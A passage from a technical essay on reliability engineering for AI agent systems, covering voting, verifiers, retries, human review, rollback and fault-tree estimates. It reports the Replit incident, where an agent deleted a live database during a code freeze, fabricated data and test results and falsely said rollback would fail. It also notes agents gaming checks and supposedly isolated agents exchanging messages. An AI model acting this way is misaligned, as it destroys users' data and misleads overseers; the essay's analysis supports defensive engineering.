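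The results for all three mixtures are within the normal variation between runs, and Nitarach ran each mixture only once, so he could easily have missed a gain of one problem. His explanation for the result is also doubtful. He argues that sampling at a high temperature already makes the attempts independent, and supports this with 19 estimates of their correlation, all negative. But when his formula is applied to one problem at a time, as he does, it always gives $-1/(N-1)$ for $N$ attempts, whatever the model did. For eight attempts, that is −0.143 whether three of them are right or seven, so the estimates are not evidence about correlation. A simpler explanation is that most of the alternative prompts were worse. When three of these prompts were each used for all eight attempts, the model solved 36, 37 and 39 problems.

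Knight and Leveson had described a similar weakness in an earlier software experiment. Its specifications were written in three specification languages, but one person had written them all, so only the form was independent. Rewording a prompt has the same limitation. If the refund policy in the prompt is out of date, five versions of the prompt will lead five copies to the same wrong decision.

Running different versions of the same code can protect against faults in the tools used to build it. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite functions from real C programs, in C or Go, and a formal checker to confirm that each new version did the same as the original. It then combined several versions in one program. This can protect against bugs in the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, because such a bug usually affects only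 particular ways of writing the code. The combined programs withstood real compiler bugs. The method gives no protection against a mistake in the original function, because every version has it.

Giving copies different information may help more than using a different model, although none of these studies measured how it affects a vote. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a government resolution that the models had not received, or to a court ruling from after their training. At most one of the 15 models answered them correctly. Supplying the missing document would probably help more than adding a sixteenth model. Copies need separate sources when a source may be wrong. If all the retailer's copies read the same delivery record, and the courier marked the wrong parcel as delivered, the copies will all refuse a valid refund. A copy that used the customer's photographs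 or the warehouse's scans might notice the error.

Variety matters less when a task has no hard steps. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, where each step was simple, copies of a single model rarely made errors on the same step once the software discarded long and malformed answers. Voting among identical copies can work very well under these conditions, and an operator can test whether they hold.

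### Measuring joint failures before paying for copies

The retailer can estimate the benefit of a vote before building one. It needs a sample of past requests with known outcomes, with each kind of request in the same proportion as in actual use. It runs every candidate copy on every request and records each answer and whether it was right.

For two copies that fail on $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ requests, independence predicts

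$$\frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

joint failures. Pato Nogueira and colleagues use this as their baseline. Suppose the retailer compares three runs of its current model, A, with one run each of models A, B and C on 1,000 requests (the figures are invented):

| | Three runs of A | One run each of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of each copy | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 70, 80 |
| Joint failures of each pair | 45, 45, 45 | 25, 26, 28 |
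| Joint failures expected if independent | 3.6, 3.6, 3.6 | 4.2, 4.8, 5.6 |
| Failures of the vote | 51 | 43 |
| Failures of the vote if independent | 10 | 14 |

The retailer can count the vote's failures by applying the voting rule to the recorded answers, without a correlation formula. The three models share far fewer failures than three runs of A, but B and C are less accurate than A, so using three models reduces the vote's failures only from 51 to 43. Compared with A alone, the three-model vote corrects 27 failures but gets 10 requests wrong that A got right, a net gain of 17 requests in 1,000 for about three times the cost. The retailer should compare this gain with what the same money would buy in other ways, such as a stronger model.

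It should also make the comparison separately for each kind of request. If two copies fail together only on disputed deliveries, for example, it could send those to its staff and use the vote for other requests. Reading some of the joint failures will often show the cause. An ambiguous instruction or a wrong database entry is usually easier to correct than to outvote, and a vote among copies that share it is unreliable.

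Twelve models can form 220 groups of three. If the retailer tries many of them, the best result will be partly luck, so the retailer should choose a group using one set of requests and measure its failure rate on another.

The copies must also be unable to influence one another, both in the test and in use. METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages in July, so operators should verify the separation.

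The main difficulty in testing whether copies fail independently is the number of requests required, as Butler and Finelli showed for separately written programs. If two copies each fail on 1% of requests and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests with no joint failures would put the joint rate below 0.3%, which is still 30 times the rate for independent copies. The retailer could reasonably conclude from this test that the copies rarely fail together, but not that it can calculate the joint rate by multiplying their individual failure rates.

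## Checking, retrying and undoing

A check accepts or rejects an agent's output before anyone uses it. Unlike voting, it needs only one run of the agent, and it can stop a wrong answer that every copy would have given. After a rejection, the software can run the agent again. But checks are also sometimes wrong, and retrying does not remove their errors.

### How accurate the accepted outputs are

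Let $a$ be the agent's accuracy, $t$ the check's true acceptance rate (the share of right outputs that it accepts), and $f$ its false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that it accepts). The check accepts a right output in a share $at$ of all runs and a wrong one in a share $(1-a)f$. The accuracy of the accepted outputs is therefore

$$\frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}$$

Suppose the refund agent decides 70% of disputed cases correctly, and a check accepts 95% of its right decisions and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the check accepts 665 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 91.7% of the accepted decisions are right. If the agent were right only 20% of the time, the same check would accept 190 right decisions and 160 wrong ones, so 54% of the accepted decisions would be right.

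*VeriCUA* (2026), a study of checks for agents that operate computers, shows the same effect. A model that judged the agents' runs accepted similar shares of failed runs on two sets of tasks, 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard. But 68.2% of the runs it accepted on OSWorld had succeeded, compared with only 42.9% on ScienceBoard. The paper's figures imply that the agents succeeded on about 44% of the OSWorld tasks and 24% of the ScienceBoard tasks, which accounts for most of the difference.

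The retailer could run the agent again on the 275 rejected cases. If every attempt has the same 70% chance of being right, the check accepts right and wrong decisions in the same proportion, so the accuracy of the accepted decisions stays at 91.7% however often the agent retries. Retrying does leave fewer cases without a decision. With unlimited attempts, 917 of the 1,000 cases get a right decision, up from 665, but 83 get a wrong one, up from 60.

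*Odds Law* puts the formula in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A check multiplies the odds by $t/f$, which is 4.75 here, so odds of 7 to 3 become about 11 to 1. This is Bayes' rule and holds for any check whose two rates are known. A second, independent check with the same rates multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, raising the accuracy from 91.7% to 98.1%. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the accuracy stays at 91.7%. If it accepts half of the wrong decisions that the first accepted, the accuracy is about 95.5%.

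*Odds Law* gives an example in which an agent is right 55% of the time and each check accepts 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Five independent checks bring the error rate below one in 1,000 with a few dozen calls, whereas a vote would need about 950 copies. The paper puts that number at about 1,400 because it uses a cautious bound. Finding five independent checks is the harder part. The paper proves that checks which all use the same evidence can never do better than the best decision based on that evidence. It contains no measurements.

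### Why later attempts are less trustworthy

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so retrying does worse than the formula suggests. Suppose the agent is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the disputes and 10% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 70%, and the check is the same as before:

| Attempts allowed | Right decision accepted | Wrong decision accepted | Nothing accepted |
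|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Unlimited | 84.0% | 16.0% | 0% |

Allowing five attempts instead of two adds as many wrong decisions as right ones, because the first two settle most of the easy cases. The chance that a case is one of the hard fifth rises to 53% after one rejection and 83% after two, so the retailer might send a case to its staff after the second rejection.

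*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the limit on retrying for language models. In an experiment with small programming tasks, the researchers used each task's original tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests as the grader. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

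They also scored each right program as 1 and gave each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try. By the same scoring, the retailer's second attempt in the table gains nothing and later ones lower the score. The accepted programs got worse much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiments covered only short programs and tests written by people.

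Later work confirms the limit and adds detail. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, paired 12 models with one another as solvers and checkers and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. The accuracy of the outputs accepted in one round predicted how much retrying would help, and the prediction was better with ten attempts than with three. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate for any number of attempts. With $s = at + (1-a)f$ as the share of outputs that the check accepts, the chance of ending up with a right output after at most $N$ attempts is

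$$\frac{at}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

This applies to a single task, so the operator has to average it over easy and hard tasks. Iyengar used it to choose the model, the number of attempts and the amount of checking from a pilot that usually had 32 graded runs per task. On new tasks, these choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best ones in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

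One of the paper's findings seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, although Iyengar presents it as a replication. On the same kind of programming task, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two studies measured different rates. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and every right program passes. At those false acceptance rates, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to detect, so the retailer needs to retest its check whenever it changes the model.

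A check can also do harm by rejecting correct outputs. In Iyengar's example, a coding agent solved 32.5% of problems in one attempt. When a model judge rejected any repair it rated below 50%, only 25.1% of problems ended with an accepted, correct repair. An operator with no time for a second attempt and nobody to take over rejected cases may be better off without such a check, unless wrong outputs are damaging.

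All these findings assume that the agent does not adapt to the check. *Odds Law* shows that a check loses its value if the agent learns to produce wrong outputs that the check accepts. This could happen when developers train the agent on the check's results, and perhaps also when the agent can read the check's code. A program that verifies mathematical proofs is much harder to exploit than a model that judges outputs.

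### What different checks can catch

For the refund agent, the main kinds of check have different blind spots:

| Kind of check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type rules | A missing order number, a negative amount | A well-formed refund to the wrong person |
| Tests | Wrong results in the cases they cover | Wrong results in other cases |
| Comparison with a database | An amount above the price paid | Errors in the database itself, bad advice |
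| A second model | A decision that conflicts with the written policy | Mistakes that it would make too |
| The same model again | Slips that occur in only some runs | Its own systematic mistakes |
| A person | Unusual cases that no rule foresaw | Whatever they lack the time or information to notice |

Type rules are easy to apply and leave little room for disagreement, but people can easily overestimate how many failures they catch. An O'Reilly article gives the example of ten agents in a row, each right 98% of the time. If validation catches and repairs 90% of failures, the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises from 81.7% to 98.0%. The article recommends checks on types, fields and ranges, but the 90% is an assumption. If most failures were well-formed and the checks caught only 20% of all failures, the chain would succeed just 85% of the time.

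Tests catch more because they run the program, but weak tests still miss some wrong repairs. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 repairs that had passed the original tests on these tasks, 15.7% were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 5.3% of tasks have this problem, so the share of wrong repairs across the whole benchmark is much lower. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 repairs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 handled the main case but not the unusual ones.

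Stricter tests can reject a correct repair because it differs from the official one. On 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the tests that *SWE-ABS* added depended on details of the official repair. Tests that an agent writes for itself can also reject correct repairs or accept wrong ones. Researchers usually assess these tests by whether they fail on the faulty program and pass on the official repair. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) points out that this does not show whether they accept other correct repairs or reject wrong ones. An agent that has misread the task will probably write tests based on the same misreading.

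Comparing the result with an expected state can produce very few false acceptances. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a manual audit of computer tasks graded by scripts that inspect the final files and settings. Every run the scripts had passed was correct, but one reviewer found 37 correct runs among those the scripts had failed, and another found 35. In one of these runs, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of allowed names. In actual use, the retailer rarely knows the expected result in advance, but it can still check parts of a decision, such as the price paid and the delivery date, against its records.

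Model judges can assess outputs that no simple rule covers, but their error rates vary widely. On *VeriCUA*'s three sets of computer tasks, a model judge accepted 15% to 28% of failed runs. Checks that a model generated for each task accepted 17% to 26%, which was slightly better on average. *VeriCUA*'s method, which inspects the application before writing the checks and may decline to give a verdict, had the lowest false acceptance rate on all three sets.

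On mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a judge picked at random from eight models accepted 93.1% of right answers but also 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority verdict of nine raised both rates, to 95.5% and 53.4%, because most of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers. On difficult science questions, however, using nine verdicts instead of one reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter. Yang and colleagues had a model judge choose between several copies' answers, and the judge was slightly less accurate than a majority vote in three of four set-ups.

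A carefully designed judge can do much better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier judges of web tasks accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, while its own judge accepted 1% to 8%. The new judge writes its criteria before it sees the run, because a model that writes them while looking at the run tends to fit them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it picks out the most relevant screenshots, which override anything the agent claims. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as a warranty added to a purchase. An expert took three weeks and 32 experiments to develop this judge, so a one-line instruction to a model is unlikely to work as well.

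Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking improved accuracy least when a model checked its own answers, and most when the checker came from a different model family. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that newer models already review their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models but only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems.

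Checks can also take place after every step, to stop a run before it does harm, but this produces more false alarms. If a check wrongly stops 1% of correct steps, independently each time, it will interrupt 39% of flawless 50-step runs. *E-valuator* (2025) uses a sequential test, which combines the scores so far, to limit the share of successful runs that set off an alarm. That limit does not determine how many failing runs go unnoticed.

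### Human review

People disagree about whether an agent has succeeded, though less than models do. Rosset and colleagues cite a study in which experts agreed on 89.3% of labels, while none of the model judges was right more than 70% of the time when it judged that an agent had succeeded. They point out that users can differ on what counts as success, such as whether an agent may book a table through a website other than the one they named.

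Time is the other limit. At one minute per request, reviewing all 10,000 daily refund requests would take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people, so the retailer has to choose which cases a person sees.

People also become less attentive when errors are rare. In tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage, psychologists have found that observers miss a larger share of weapons when weapons hardly ever appear. A reviewer's false acceptance rate may therefore rise as the agent improves, and a reviewer who ends up approving everything only adds delay. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of errors when the agent fails one time in ten, and 50% when it fails one time in a hundred (the figures are invented). The agent then makes a tenth as many errors, but the share of all decisions that are wrong and still approved falls only by a factor of four, from 2% to 0.5%.

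The retailer can measure this by planting decisions it knows are wrong among the real ones, as airports do with fake images of weapons. Planting errors also means the reviewer sees them more often. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the reviewer will learn to recognise them.

*Odds Law* includes a standard rule for deciding which cases to hand over. If a handoff costs $c_h$ and a wrong decision costs $c_w$, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is above

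$$1 - \frac{c_h}{c_w}$$

With the retailer's invented costs, a handoff costs 5 dollars and a refund to the wrong person costs 5,000, so the agent should issue a refund only if it is more than 99.9% likely to have the right person. Wrongly refusing a refund costs 20 dollars, so the agent can refuse if the refusal is at least 75% likely to be correct. This rule requires trustworthy probabilities, which agents do not yet provide. In the Princeton study, the most accurate agent's confidence was barely better than chance at picking out its failures. Until agents' confidence becomes more reliable, the retailer can decide when to hand off using other facts, such as a large amount, a recently changed account or two rejections by the check.

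### Why actions are harder to correct than answers

The retailer can discard a wrong answer until someone uses it, but once the bank has sent a payment, even a unanimous vote that the payment was wrong does not recover the money. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always restore by deleting the latest text, from the state of the outside world, which software can only partly restore.

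*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. The retailer can restore a changed case status exactly, but it can cancel store credit only if the customer has not spent it. It cannot unsend an email, though it can send an apology.

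Database engineers have used the saga pattern for this problem since 1987. It splits a long job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action that undoes it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the pattern to agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions and has a separate agent undo them. A model can also make mistakes when it writes compensating actions, so the retailer should test them before relying on them.

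Some actions also destroy the information needed to reverse them, so *CoAgent* (2026) builds the undo into each tool. Before acting, the tool saves whatever a reversal would require, such as a full copy of a database it is about to delete. It then acts and keeps a script that restores the earlier state. The system marks emails and payments as unrecoverable and holds them until the agents whose work comes first have finished.

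Undoing changes to files can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. But the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that few systems can undo effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, and these effects matter most.

Operators can also use simpler measures from ordinary software engineering. The first is to make requests safe to repeat. If the bank's reply to a refund request times out, the agent cannot tell whether the bank has paid. Suppose this happens after 1% of 10,000 completed refunds a day and the agent retries each one. The bank then pays 100 customers twice every day. To prevent this, the software attaches a unique key to each refund, and the bank ignores any request whose key it has already processed. Ordinary code should derive the key from the order and the returned item, because an agent that restarts might generate a new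 one.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. The rollback erases every change made to that state since the checkpoint, including legitimate orders and other agents' work, so frequent checkpoints reduce the loss. A rollback does not undo emails already sent or payments already made.

With staged changes, the agent's work takes effect a little at a time. If the agent has to correct 50,000 prices, the software can apply 50 and have someone inspect them before it continues. If one price in ten is wrong, the first 50 will almost certainly include an error. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, they will probably all be right, so this method mainly protects against mistakes that affect many prices. Holding each payment for an hour works similarly, because the retailer can cancel it within that hour.

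Limits on permissions work even when every check has failed. For example, the agent's account might be unable to delete records, pay more than 200 dollars, or pay anyone but the original buyer. Such limits cap the damage from bad decisions but don't improve the agent's decisions. They also block some legitimate work, which a person then has to handle.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software, and after repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent had also reportedly invented data and test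 results. SFist (2025) adds that it had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He got the data back. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, but he wrote in his own post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (data from the live application).

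The measures discussed above would have acted at different points:

| Measure | When it acts | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to change anything | Before the agent chooses a command | None, because the agent had this instruction |
| Type rules | Before the command runs | None, because a deletion is a valid command |
| Review by a second model | Before the command runs | A fair chance of stopping it, since it plainly broke the freeze |
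| Approval by a person, enforced by software | Before the command runs | Stops it if the person reads the request |
| No permission to delete live data | When the command runs | Stops it |
| Separate database for development | When the command runs | The agent deletes only test data |
| Keys that make requests safe to repeat | When a command runs again | None, because the first deletion did the damage |
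| Staged changes | While the change takes effect | Limits the loss if the software can split up the deletion |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Afterwards | Restores the data as of the checkpoint |

Lemkin had asked for a freeze and for approval of every change, but both rules existed only as text that the agent read. They would probably have prevented the deletion if software had enforced them. Masad said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. According to Fortune, the company also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or on anyone paying attention. However, an application eventually has to go live, and whoever or whatever moves changes into production still needs permission to change real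 data.

Only rollback helped at the time, and Lemkin nearly did not use it because he believed the agent. Operators should test recovery by restoring a checkpoint before anything goes wrong, and should keep checkpoints where the agent cannot delete them.

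## Estimating the reliability of the whole system

The retailer's refund system might now consist of one agent that looks up the order, three copies of another agent that decide the case, and a program that counts their votes. The retailer can measure the system's failure rate directly by running complete requests through it. But those runs become weaker evidence whenever a part changes, and a single overall rate does not show which part to improve. The retailer can instead test the parts separately and calculate how their failures combine. This takes four steps: drawing the workflow, listing the combinations of failures that make it fail, assigning each part a failure probability and its uncertainty, and weighting the results by the operational profile.

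### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from the failure of the whole system and works down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The refund system fails if the lookup is wrong, the vote count is wrong, or at least two copies decide wrongly. The smallest combinations of failures that make the system fail, called minimal cut sets, are a wrong lookup alone, a wrong vote count alone, and wrong decisions by any of the three pairs of copies.

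Suppose the lookup fails on 3% of requests, each copy fails on 10%, the program never miscounts, and all failures are independent. The vote then fails on 2.8% of requests, and the system on

$$1 - (1-0.03)(1-0.028) = 5.7\%$$

More copies cannot bring this below 3%, because every copy works from the same wrong order.

This tree assumes that a wrong lookup always ruins the result, but the copies might notice that the order doesn't match the complaint. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it influences, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. If the vote goes wrong on 2.8% of requests when the lookup is right and on 60% when it is wrong, the system fails on

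$$0.97 \times 2.8\% + 0.03 \times 60\% = 4.5\%$$

The retailer can also use the network to reason backwards from a failure to its likely cause. Wrong lookups account for 1.8 of the 4.5 percentage points, so when a refund goes wrong, there is a 40% chance that the lookup was wrong.

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) applies a Bayesian network to four agents that prepare insurance data, model the claims, review the work and explain it. In the paper's example, most steps had a confidence of around 80%, but the whole workflow had only 55%, because the model, its review and its explanation must all succeed. For comparison, three independent steps at 80% would all succeed 51% of the time.

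These confidence figures come from the probabilities that each language model assigned to its own tokens, adjusted using test runs. The researchers warn that the result does not prove an output correct, and their data support this. Llama 2 had the highest confidence for the whole workflow, 73%, but detected problems in only 45% of the datasets the researchers had deliberately altered. Qwen2.5 had 60% confidence and detected problems in 90% of them. Altering the data changed each model's average confidence by less than two percentage points. A retailer that wants a failure rate should therefore fill the tables with results from graded runs.

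Neither method handles loops well. When the reviewing agent sends work back, Custers and Aslansefat enter only the final accepted version, which hides that later attempts tend to be less trustworthy. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. Their network helped most with questions that need several steps of reasoning. They name its fixed OR gate as a limitation because it cannot represent a later step correcting an earlier step's error.

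### Shared causes and voter errors

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include common-cause failures, in which several copies fail at once for one shared reason. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each copy's failure probability $q$ comes from causes that defeat every copy together. The shared part $q_c$ and the independent remainder $q_i$ are

$$q_c = \beta q \qquad\qquad q_i = \frac{q - q_c}{1 - q_c}$$

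A vote of three then fails if the shared cause occurs or, when it does not, if at least two copies fail independently:

$$q_{\text{vote}} = q_c + (1-q_c)(3q_i^2 - 2q_i^3)$$

If the voter itself fails with probability $v$, the total is $v + (1-v)\,q_{\text{vote}}$.

| | Copies that fail 10% of the time | Copies that fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies, perfect voter | 2.8% | 0.03% |
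| A fifth of each copy's failures shared | 3.9% | 0.22% |
| The same, and the voter fails 1% of the time | 4.8% | 1.2% |

With the weaker copies, voting still makes the system fail half as often as a single copy, but with the better copies, the same voter makes it fail slightly more often than a single copy.

The retailer can estimate $\beta$ from joint failures. In the earlier invented test of model A, each run failed on 60 of 1,000 requests and each pair of runs failed together on 45, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.75. The $\beta$ model then predicts that the vote will fail on about 45 requests, but the retailer counted 51. The prediction is too low because some causes make two runs fail but not the third, and two failures are enough to lose the vote.

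Anchan and Sen use a similar idea to compare parallel copies with one agent that thinks for longer. In their simplest case, copies with error rate $\varepsilon$ and correlation $\rho$ cannot get below an error rate of $\rho\varepsilon$. For copies that fail 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 2%. If a single agent could reach 1.5% by thinking for longer, no number of copies would match it.

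### Uncertain failure rates and uncertain use

The simplest way to handle uncertain failure rates is to calculate the system's failure rate twice, once with every part at the low end of its range and once with every part at the high end. This works for a vote because raising a copy's failure rate can only raise the vote's. If each of three independent copies fails on between 5% and 15% of requests, the vote fails on between 0.7% and 6.1%, so the high end is about eight times the low end for the vote, compared with three times for each copy.

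Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, obtain such ranges with Bayesian statistics. Instead of choosing one prior, they calculate the result for a whole set of priors and report the lowest and highest. They illustrate this with a coin that lands heads in 3 of 10 flips. A prior equivalent to $a$ earlier heads and $b$ earlier tails gives an estimate of

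$$\frac{3+a}{10+a+b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ can each lie anywhere between 1 and 3, the estimate ranges from 29% to 43%. (The paper prints 31% to 38%, but its own formula gives the wider range.)

Their method also lets a tester with few results on one kind of task draw on results from related kinds, such as tasks in another programming language. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools need a different model. The retailer could therefore use the method for an agent that starts each refund request afresh, but not for one that keeps memory of earlier customers.

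The operational profile is uncertain too. Tunctürk and colleagues give a range for it based on a log of past use. If $m$ of $M$ logged requests are of one kind, the estimated share of that kind lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is the weight of the prior, measured in requests. If 5 of 98 logged refund requests are disputes and $s$ is 2, disputes make up 5% to 7% of requests. With the earlier failure rates of 0.5% for simple requests and 10.5% for disputes, the overall rate is between 1.0% and 1.2%.

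That range reflects only the choice of prior and leaves out the sampling error from having just 98 requests in the log. Wilson's interval for 5 in 98 runs from 2.2% to 11.4%, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.6%, even if the retailer knew both failure rates exactly.

### The chemical-hazard study

Tunctürk and colleagues combined these methods in a study of chemical hazard statements. In their system, one agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard codes. The researchers replaced only the third agent, using three copies built on different models. A program then keeps every code that a majority of the copies report. The researchers gave the copies saved pages, so the results don't measure errors by the first two agents.

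Each copy attempted nine substances ten times. None failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The table gives the results for the seven harder substances, which have several statements each. It also gives the estimated overall failure rate if harder substances make up 80% of use, a share that the researchers assumed and did not measure:

| | Failed runs on harder substances | Estimated overall failure rate |
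|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the separate results | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its actual outcomes | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote should be compared with the best single model, since a designer who decides against voting still has to pick one. The vote did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, because the other two models can outvote it when they are both wrong. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would fail on 4.3% of runs with the harder substances (10.1% of 42.9%). At these failure rates, the vote would beat GPT-5-mini only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than about 8% of these runs.

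In the actual test, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although if they failed independently, we would expect about three such runs. This is weak evidence that their failures are separate, because all of Gemini's failures came from one of the seven substances and all of Qwen's from three others. If one substance for Gemini and three for Qwen were chosen at random, there would be a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap.

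The vote failed only once, for a different reason. A server error left Gemini without an answer for acetone, so the two remaining copies had to agree on each code, and one of them left a code out. The researchers did not include this fallback rule in their network. They recommend treating the rule that combines the answers as another part to test, including what it does when a copy is unavailable.

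The calculation assumed that the voter fails in 0.1% of runs. If it failed in 5% of runs, the calculated failure rate of the whole system would be 8.3% to 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone. If the voter failed in 10% of runs, the system's rate would be 13.1% to 15.5%.

Shared causes appear to matter far less in this calculation because the shared part is defined as a fraction of the best model's failure rate, which is tiny. Raising that fraction from zero to one increases the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. A cause that affected only Gemini and Qwen would not be counted, although those two models failing together is the main threat to the vote. If Qwen had failed on every run where Gemini did, the vote would have failed on about 10% of the harder runs.

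Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is better. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the calculated range for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%, which overlaps almost entirely with GPT-5-mini's. By the rule of three, showing that GPT-5-mini fails on fewer than 4.3% of harder substances would require testing about 70 different ones without a failure. The nine were also not a random sample, and their classifications are public, so the models may have learned some of the answers in training.

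The researchers also varied the assumed share of easier substances from 5% to 35%, which widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. More tests would therefore narrow the estimate more than better data on use would, at least for this invented range of shares.

### How errors pass between agents

The three copies in the chemical study never communicated. In many systems, however, agents divide up the work and read one another's results, so one agent can repeat, worsen or correct another's mistake. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of arranging several. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks and gave each arrangement the same total token budget.

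The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents under a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the logs, how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how much more often tasks failed. The paper puts the ratio of task failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, though its averages imply a lower ratio for coordinated agents. A single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent agents on 37.0% and coordinated agents on 46.3%, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent and coordinated agents hardly more often. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for their other measurements.

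Nor do the results for independent agents count against voting. The software simply joined their outputs together, without comparing them or taking a majority.

The kind of task mattered much more. On financial research, where agents can study company filings and news separately, a coordinated group raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the same arrangement lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

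A coordinator caught some errors and introduced others. Agents left out necessary earlier information at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% when working alone and 8.3% under a coordinator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a coordinator and 12.4% when the agents also exchanged messages directly. A fault tree for such a system therefore needs an entry for coordination as well as for each agent.

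Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If this holds for newer models, which succeed more often on their own, dividing the work among agents would help less often. But the average attempt had only 4,800 tokens for reasoning, shared among all the agents. An operator who gives each agent a full token budget may get different results.

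### What safety standards require

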